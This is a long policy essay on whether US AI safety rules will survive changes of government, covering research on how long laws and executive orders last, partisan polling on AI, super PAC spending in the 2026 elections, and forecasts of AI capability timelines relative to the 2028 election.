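Congress amends existing laws tens of thousands of times each two-year term, so a federal law can survive in name while its contents change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined which significant laws later Congresses amended and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This is surprising because politicians often present a bipartisan deal as the way to make a law last. Perhaps a compromise leaves both sides with something they want to fix.

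Any AI law passed in 2027 would probably be this sort of compromise, because it would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. A party that won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 might be able to write a more durable law. This supports the view that the decisive politics is still to come, but that party may be hostile to safety rules.

Federal programmes are vulnerable for similar reasons. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every domestic programme that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were often ended or restructured, especially when the parties' strength in Congress had changed a lot since the programme began.

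Outright repeal of a major law is harder. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied more than 130 years of repeals and found that repeals spike when the majority party is united and when it has just returned from a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1994. In Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa predicted that Republicans would find it surprisingly difficult to repeal Democratic laws after taking control of Washington in 2025. They did end many of the clean energy tax credits in the 2022 climate law, but through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A rule about testing AI models would be much harder to repeal that way than a programme that pays for the tests.

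Federal agencies are terminated more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. For example, Republicans promised in 1994 to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. After winning a majority, they closed only the Bureau of Mines. The Geological Survey survived and absorbed the National Biological Service.

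An agency's risk of termination doesn't simply fall with age. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians terminate an agency only after they have learned enough about it, so its first years can be safer than the ones that follow. On this theory, America's three-year-old AI institute may not yet have reached the age when termination is most likely.

Presidents can revoke an executive order with a signature, but they usually don't. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) analysed nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, 74% were never revoked, and an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party. The study extended *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), which found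 that presidents tend to revoke orders they disagree with.

Many of the orders in these figures survive because they are routine or forgotten, and presidents have revoked their predecessors' orders more aggressively since the data end. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked 9 of Bush's and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

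| Type of measure | Period studied | How many survived |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that voters narrowly approved | Since 1900 | Just under 80% in force after 100 years |
| Federal agencies | 1946–1997 | 38% still in existence in 1997 |
| Non-ceremonial executive orders | 1937–2021 | 89% not revoked in the next presidential term |

The rows cover different lengths of time, so they give only a rough ranking of the three types. Only the research behind the first row estimates what would have happened if the measure had failed. An executive order that lasts fifty years may have changed nothing if the next president would have signed a similar one anyway.

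Conflict between the branches of government seems to make executive orders last longer. Thrower suggests in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that orders written during such conflict are of higher quality and have wider support. A president facing a hostile Congress may also avoid extreme orders, which leaves a successor with less to object to. Trump will face a Democratic Congress for the next two years, so an AI order he signs in 2027 may be more moderate than one he signed in 2025 and last longer.

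### What makes a rule hard to remove

The most reliable protection for a rule is to have many veto points, meaning people or bodies that can each block a change. Repealing a federal law usually takes the House, 60 senators and the president, while the president alone can revoke an executive order. But veto points also make new laws harder to pass, and in 2026 there was little federal AI law for them to protect.

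A policy may also last because it gives people a reason to keep it. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, modelled this mathematically. If a government protects an industry from imports for a few years, companies build factories that make money only under protection. They will then pay more to keep the policy than they would have paid to get it. Foster (2024), in *Persistent Unilateral Action*, argues that even a presidential policy can survive a hostile successor if it strengthens the groups that favour it. His example is cannabis, where Trump's Justice Department failed to reverse the lenient policy of Obama's.

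Freitas-Groff found no sign in the referendums that policies build their own support, which suggests that most policies survive for other reasons. Building support may still explain important exceptions such as Social Security, the American state pension, which tens of millions of people would defend. AI safety rules are poorly suited to building support this way, because somebody who avoids a disaster because a company tested its model will never know it. The people with the clearest interest in keeping the rules may be the auditors who sell the tests, and they are a small group compared with pensioners.

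Companies can come to defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. A developer that has hired a safety team and written its procedures gets little of that money back if the rule disappears, and may prefer that its competitors face the same costs. But this works only after the rule takes effect, because until then companies can still save the money by getting it delayed or cancelled. A long transition period gives them more time to try.

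Agencies with their own staff add another kind of protection, because experts who can test a model are useful even to a government that dislikes the reason they were hired. However, a new government can give them different work, which is much easier than abolishing the agency.

Some decisions last because nobody can reverse their effects. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on which equipment the police received. The military had already scrapped much of what the police returned, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up the old vehicles during target practice. Among non-ceremonial orders, presidents revoked 21% of those with hard-to-reverse results and 30% of the others.

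With AI, this mechanism favours people who want to build over people who want to regulate. If a president leases federal land for data centres, the next one can refuse new leases, but the buildings will still be there. A requirement that developers test their models is easier to undo, because a successor can end it for all future models in a day. Safety policy also has a few irreversible results, such as published test methods and information companies have already disclosed, but they are small by comparison.

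### Four early AI measures

Four measures from the first years of AI safety policy have now met a hostile government, and they have fared very differently.

| Measure | Main protection | Main weakness | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Almost none | One signature could end it | Revoked after just under 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Expert staff | No law of its own | Renamed and redirected |
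| EU AI Act (2024) | Several veto points | Long transition period | In force in part, with proposed delays |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | State law, low cost to companies | Congress can override it | In force |

Biden's order was repealed, although presidents leave most of their opponents' orders alone. It was unusually prominent, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it. It also mostly told agencies to write reports and rules, a kind of order that Lowande and Poznansky would class as easy to reverse. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on reporting by AI developers, so companies had little investment in compliance to protect.

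Revoking Biden's order ended its legal force, but the problem that had led Biden to write it remained. Some of the order's ideas came back in Trump's own order of June 2026.

The government's ability to respond in 2026 came partly from the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's first director left within weeks of Trump's return to office. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and told it to focus on national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

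The institute kept testing models, and its technical staff largely preserved its ability to tell the government whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but they did not preserve its role as an official voice for caution. No law establishes the institute, so a future commerce secretary could change its mission again, either toward caution or further away from it.

The EU AI Act has much stronger legal protection. Only the European Commission can formally propose amending it, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states must then agree, so no single election can remove it. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

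The delays concern the parts that had not yet taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products like machinery, the new date would be August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but companies that had not yet paid to comply also had a lot to gain from a delay. The main duties for general-purpose models, which mattered most to people worried about severe risks, were more secure. The proposal left them in place, and most leading developers had already signed a code of practice on how to meet them.

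SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, despite Trump's order against state AI laws. The president can't repeal a state law himself, so he needs a judge to strike it down or Congress to override it, and the 99–1 vote showed how difficult it can be to get Congress to do so. The law also requires little of the large companies, most of which had begun publishing safety frameworks before California required them. They would gain little from the repeal of this law alone, although many would like one national standard to replace the growing number of state laws.

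California's own politics are a smaller threat to the law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but his successor can't repeal it without the legislature that passed it. The law could still become outdated because it identifies frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A state department must recommend better definitions every year, but legislators don't have to adopt them.

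A federal deal that many safety advocates might support is the greater danger to SB 53. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits that SB 53 doesn't, California's law would lose much of its force, but the duties it introduced would continue in a federal law that is harder to repeal. If Congress instead overrode the states and set only weak standards, the veto points that make federal law hard to repeal would also make that mistake hard to correct.

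## Whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

How long an AI rule survives will depend partly on whether one party or both support it. Views that become part of a party's identity can last for decades regardless of events, as American views on climate change have, but policy based on them changes whenever the other party wins. A change of government does much less harm to policies that both parties support.

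A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a president starts a programme for testing AI models, and each of the next three presidential elections is a coin toss. If the other party would end the programme whenever it won, the chance of the programme surviving all three elections is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

If the other party would instead keep the programme 80% of the time, the chance of surviving one election is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the chance of surviving all three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

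A rule is more likely to last if both parties still want it after new politicians have replaced the ones who made the deal. A bipartisan vote isn't enough, and Maltzman and Shipan found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable.

### Three models of opinion

Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed the theory of issue evolution in a 1989 book about race in American politics. In their model, politicians divide over an issue first, voters follow over many years, and the division lasts. Until the early 1960s, voters couldn't easily tell the parties apart on civil rights, because many southern Democrats were segregationists and many Republicans supported civil rights laws. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act that his opponent, President Lyndon Johnson, had signed. Voters noticed the difference and gradually sorted themselves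 by party to match.

According to the elite-cue model, which owes most to John Zaller's work in the early 1990s, people who know little about a subject adopt the view of politicians they already trust. This habit helped divide voters over climate change. Voters' views can shift quickly and in either direction, so a gap between the parties can close if their leaders start to agree. When a party's leaders disagree with each other, its voters have no clear cue to follow.

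In Christopher Wlezien's 1995 thermostatic model, people ask for more of a policy when they are getting less than they want, and for less once the government goes further than they want. For example, Americans' support for more defence spending fell after Ronald Reagan increased it in the early 1980s. Supporters of both parties can shift their views in the same direction at the same time.

| Model | Prediction for AI | Prediction if a strict AI law passes in 2027 |
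|---|---|---|
| Issue evolution | Politicians divide by party, then voters do, and the gap keeps growing | The party that opposed the law campaigns against it for years |
| Elite cues | Republican voters follow Trump, whichever way he turns | Opinion depends on whose leaders backed the law |
| Thermostatic | Voters in both parties want more rules while the government resists them | Demand for further rules falls in both parties |

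### Why early AI bills didn't divide the parties

Between 2019 and 2022, Republicans and Democrats in state legislatures often passed AI bills together. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for their paper *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The paper also includes four case studies of AI regulations passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

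They looked for four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who lobbies for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. For example, a bill about software that helps judges set bail easily turns into an argument about race and crime, on which the parties already have positions, while a bill about software that sets insurance prices may not.

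In the early years neither party owned AI as an issue, so supporters of a bill could present it as part of whichever policy area offered the least resistance, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Supporters could also call on academics, whom both parties trusted, and propose flexible remedies.

Cooperation between the parties has since become harder. AI is now linked to issues already associated with one party, and lobbyists are better organised. Legislators who agreed on mild measures now have to decide on stronger ones, which are more likely to divide them.

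The survey's obvious weakness is that fewer than 2% of the legislators replied. The case studies include only bills that became law, so they can't show how many others failed because of party disputes. But the theory fits what happened to AI safety at the national level. Republicans distrusted "safety" when it included bias and misinformation, but a Republican president asked to inspect new models when the subject was cyberattacks.

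*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger survey of elected county, city and township officials, with 524 respondents in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

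OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the most likely reason for the change, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. Federal policy on AI had barely moved by then, so the officials weren't reacting against it, which is how the thermostatic model would explain the change.

The officials from the two parties agreed much more about what AI would do than about what the government should do. Most expected more surveillance and misinformation, for instance, but Democrats more strongly supported nearly every specific remedy, from auditing AI used in hiring to retraining workers. A scare about AI may therefore lead both parties to agree that a law is needed while they still disagree about what to put in it.

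### The "looming partisan battle"

"Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", a study of about 6,000 adults in the US and Canada, has attracted attention as a sign that this cooperation will end. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues published it in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. A news article about the study, Dolan (2026), has a more dramatic title, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

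Borwein and colleagues asked people how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then statistically sorted people by patterns in their answers and found four groups. One group expected AI to help workers and consumers, while another thought companies would use it to replace people and save money. Those who felt threatened preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses. The optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for example by paying for retraining. According to Dolan, these beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, which would make it easy for politicians to exploit them.

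The survey is good evidence that the parties could divide over AI and jobs, but weaker evidence that they are dividing, because one survey can't show a trend. It also provides little evidence of a divide over severe risks, since someone who expects AI to create plenty of jobs may still want the government to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

### What voters wanted in 2026

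The most informative recent poll is from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The centre interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

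About eight in ten Americans thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. They differed more on whether the government should prioritize limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, subjects they already disagreed on before AI. Jacobson and colleagues' theory would predict this pattern.

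The agreement on human control is weak evidence of agreement on specific policies, because hardly anyone would tell a pollster they oppose it. A question about a licensing agency, or a 90-day delay before companies can use a new model, would probably divide people more.

It is more informative to ask people to choose between safety and innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, which asked which of the two they prioritised in AI. Safety was the choice of 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans. The results sheet names neither a pollster nor a sponsor, so the poll deserves less trust than AP-NORC's. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) asked about data centres within ten miles of people's homes.

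| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comes before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Would support a data centre nearby (CNBC) | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

The gap is widest on the question that mentions Trump and narrowest on the one about safety itself. Republicans were far from united even on Trump's handling of AI. In the same sample, 40% of them approved of it and 42% weren't sure, while 77% approved of his performance as president.

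Several other polls from the autumn found majorities in favour of rules on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

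Pollsters disagree about whether AI as an issue benefits either party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage in September. In AP-NORC's poll that month, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. Question wording may explain the difference, since people who distrust both parties will often still pick one if asked. A party that thinks AI wins it votes has a reason to emphasise its differences with the other side.

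Some organisations that publish AI polls also campaign on the subject. The AI Policy Institute, whose polls appear regularly in the press, advocates regulation. After the midterms, Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, released a survey in which Democrats led by 21 points among battleground voters on AI data centres (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Hart Research, a respectable firm, conducted the survey, but a campaign group can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos have no comparable stake in the result.

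### Concern, salience and data centres

People can worry about AI without voting because of it. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but AI's salience, the weight voters give it compared with other issues, was low for most of the year. By June, it still ranked only 29th of the 39 issues measured by the firm Blue Rose Research, although it had risen in importance faster than any other (Fortune (2026)).

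NBC's exit poll showed that many more voters called the subject important by November, but its question combined AI with data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day, 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important to them or their most important issue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Neither result measures how much voters care about catastrophic risk.

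The CNBC poll shows how far apart the two subjects can be. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. So some people who want American companies to build more powerful AI would rather they did it somewhere else. (The majority in that poll can't count as opposed to regulation either, because the option they chose included it.)

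Jobs are a separate issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. A politician could win his vote by promising to keep human drivers, without mentioning the testing of frontier models.

Safety advocates can still gain from this anger, because it makes legislators willing to vote against the industry. But relying on it is risky. Democrats are much more hostile to data centres than Republicans are, and environmental protection is already a Democratic issue. If voters come to think of AI safety as part of the campaign against data centres, Republicans who would have accepted tests for dangerous capabilities may reject them.

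### Disagreements inside the parties

Politicians haven't yet divided neatly by party. A Republican and a Democrat jointly proposed rules on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act. The Democrat, Lori Trahan, now wants a stronger version. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she proposes that independent evaluators work inside the largest AI companies and that developers report near misses. Under her proposal, the government could order a company to fix a problem or pause a model if it failed to reduce a catastrophic risk.

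It isn't clear how many Republicans would vote for the power to pause a model. Jacobson and colleagues found that agreement on AI tends to break down when legislators move from mild remedies to strong ones, and a pause power would be much stronger than published safety plans. Trahan argues that Congress should act quickly because the next president will inherit whatever it does or fails to do in the next two years.

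Republicans were already divided in 2026 over whether states should regulate AI. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia refused, made an issue of the AI industry's political money, and won his state Senate contest in June (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). In Congress, Hawley and Blackburn have often wanted to restrict AI companies, while Cruz has wanted to protect them from state laws.

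Democrats have their own disagreements. Pelosi and Newsom opposed SB 1047, though most Democrats in California's legislature voted for it. Many construction unions want to build the data centres that other Democratic voters want to stop. Some Democrats care mainly about jobs and discrimination, so they might put little effort into a bill that deals only with severe risks.

Stokel-Walker profiles eight people who may run for president in 2028. The Republicans are Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. The Democrats are Newsom, Harris, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Senator Jon Ossoff and the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg.

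Vance has the most clearly sceptical record. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, he said their request for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". He worries that regulation would give China the lead and protect large companies from smaller competitors. But he also distrusts large technology companies and says AI must benefit American workers, so he might accept rules he could present as a check on corporate power.

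DeSantis is closer to many Democrats on one important question, because he has defended states' right to regulate AI against Trump's attempts to stop them. Among the Democrats, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests he will accept reporting rules more readily than a law that lets the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Harris asked in 2023 for equal attention to AI's existing harms and its existential threats. Ossoff voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, but so did 98 other senators, so his vote is weak evidence of his own views.

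These differences could matter a great deal if Herd is right that the primaries are important. A contest between Vance and a Democrat who promised strict rules would give voters a clear choice, as the contest between Goldwater and Johnson did in 1964. If the Republicans nominated someone like DeSantis, voters might find it much harder to tell which party was stricter on AI.

### The rival political groups

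People who spend money on AI politics have mostly avoided choosing a party. They work through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future, the larger network by early fundraising, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

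Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Leading the Future's are Think Big and American Mission, respectively, and Public First's are Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. According to one tracker, AI super PACs have spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The results below come mainly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

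| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First spent about $15 million for Alex Bores, and Leading the Future over $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and an allied group spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
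| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future spent $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D), and Public First $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |

In Florida, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat and the network that wants safeguards supported the Republican. The Democrat's victory therefore counts as a win for the industry's side, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and the Republican Party's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for those losses than the candidates' views on AI.

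Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear success for Leading the Future. In South Carolina, the industry's money may have hurt its candidate, since her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Trahan writes that candidates who promised rules on AI obviously won. Many did, but so did many Democrats who said little about AI.

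Neither network's overall win rate would be a good measure of its influence, because super PACs often back candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the loser in nine of the twelve decided by the morning after the election. That figure combines the two industries, so we can't tell from it how the AI super PACs did alone.

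The advertisements often had little to do with AI. One that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). It told voters nothing about where Republicans stand on safety rules. Advertisements that avoid the issue may help win some seats, but they don't lead voters to connect a position on AI with a party.

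### Which model fits

The thermostatic model fits public opinion best so far, though not by much. Since January 2025 the federal government has mostly resisted binding rules on AI, and by the autumn of 2026 majorities of voters wanted more of them. Large majorities in both parties put safety ahead of innovation, even though the president had called for AI development at full speed.

But AI also became far more capable in those two years, and the heads of the leading companies started asking for a slowdown. Either change could have produced the same opinions even under a government that favoured regulation. The local officials' change of mind between 2022 and 2023 shows that a new capability can change opinions in both parties without any provocation from Washington. To test this properly, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after the government tightened its rules.

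The elite-cue model predicts Republican opinion poorly if Trump is the only leader who counts, because Republicans who approve of him as president often don't share his priorities on AI. But they have heard conflicting messages from Hawley and Bannon on one side and Sacks and Vance on the other, and Trump himself has both mocked safety rules and asked to inspect new models. Many Republican voters may not know what their party's position is. The MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll preferred continued development to a pause by two to one, which could be an early sign of how Republican voters would respond if the party's leaders agreed on a message.

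It is too soon to tell whether AI safety is undergoing issue evolution. The parties' voters are 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. That gap is already larger than the one on global warming in 1998, when voters in both parties held almost the same views, although the questions are too different for a close comparison. But the parties' politicians are not clearly divided on rules for frontier models. They could divide quickly if Democrats passed a strict bill with only a few Republican votes, Trump vetoed it, and both parties campaigned on the veto in 2028.

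If a strict law passes in 2027, the thermostatic model predicts that many voters will decide the problem is under control and lose interest. Politicians would then gain less by promising further rules in 2028, which would make it harder to pass a modest law first and strengthen it later. The same loss of interest might protect the law from repeal, since Freitas-Groff found that policies last longer when the public isn't paying attention.

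## When transformative AI may arrive, set against the electoral calendar

How much the 2028 election matters for AI depends partly on what AI can already do when the winner takes office. The best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

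If that pace continued until January 2029, the horizon would double a little over seven more times and reach roughly 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. McGuire similarly projects that models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, though a model that can finish tasks 250 times as long isn't 250 times more capable in any ordinary sense.

Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The best models passed that easier range some time ago, so it doesn't inflate the latest doublings, but it makes the older part of the trend a poor guide.

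ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At METR's latest pace, an error that large equals only about four months of progress.

A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most have answers a computer can check, and current training methods work best on tasks of that kind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

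*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies that the same models can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. A capability the trend predicts for the end of 2027 would then reach real workplaces in mid-2029, under a different president. Naam thinks real-world task lengths are also growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer. However, Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and may be well ahead of both companies.

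### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Forecasts that put transformative AI in 2027 or 2028 mostly assume that AI will do more and more of the research that improves it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from such automation. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But a month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

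METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

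Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), which is that Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments. If either is right, the speed-up was real but won't necessarily keep compounding.

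A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In that trend, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, so nine months at the new rate would lower it more than five years at the old one.

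gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a duller explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company can only catch up like this once. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, but only as a hypothesis (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

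Even if AI soon automates AI research, transformative AI may take longer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's findings as strong evidence that this automation is close, but only moderate evidence that it would set off accelerating progress towards superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that many sceptics expect AI to need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. So AI research could be automated under Trump, with most of the economic change coming under a successor.

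### From forecasts to presidential terms

The most detailed recent forecasts are about an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought an automated coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

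To turn such dates into shares for each period, we assume that probability builds up evenly on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, so the second year adds as much as the third and fourth together. We round the shares in the table to the nearest 5%.

| Forecast | Event | Before 2029 | 2029–2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | 75% | 15–25% | Up to 10% |
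| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | At least 35–65% | Not given | Not given |
| Survey of researchers, 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 15% | 20% | 65% |

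The choice of scale matters most for the later dates. Linear interpolation would change Lifland's August shares to about 35%, 20% and 45%.

The fourth row comes from *AI 2040*, in which the AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI "probably" within 1 to 10 years. The shares in this row are especially rough because they are calculated as if arrival in that range were certain and equally likely at any point in the nine years.

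By November the same group was much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to the definition of transformative AI. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, so the forecast is weaker if the speed-up in that report has a different explanation.

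The survey gives much later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Outperforming people at every task is a higher bar than an automated coder, and the survey is three years old. Its dates are probably too late as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress, though they did better than both the public and professional forecasters. Todd also found that company leaders had expected slightly too much.

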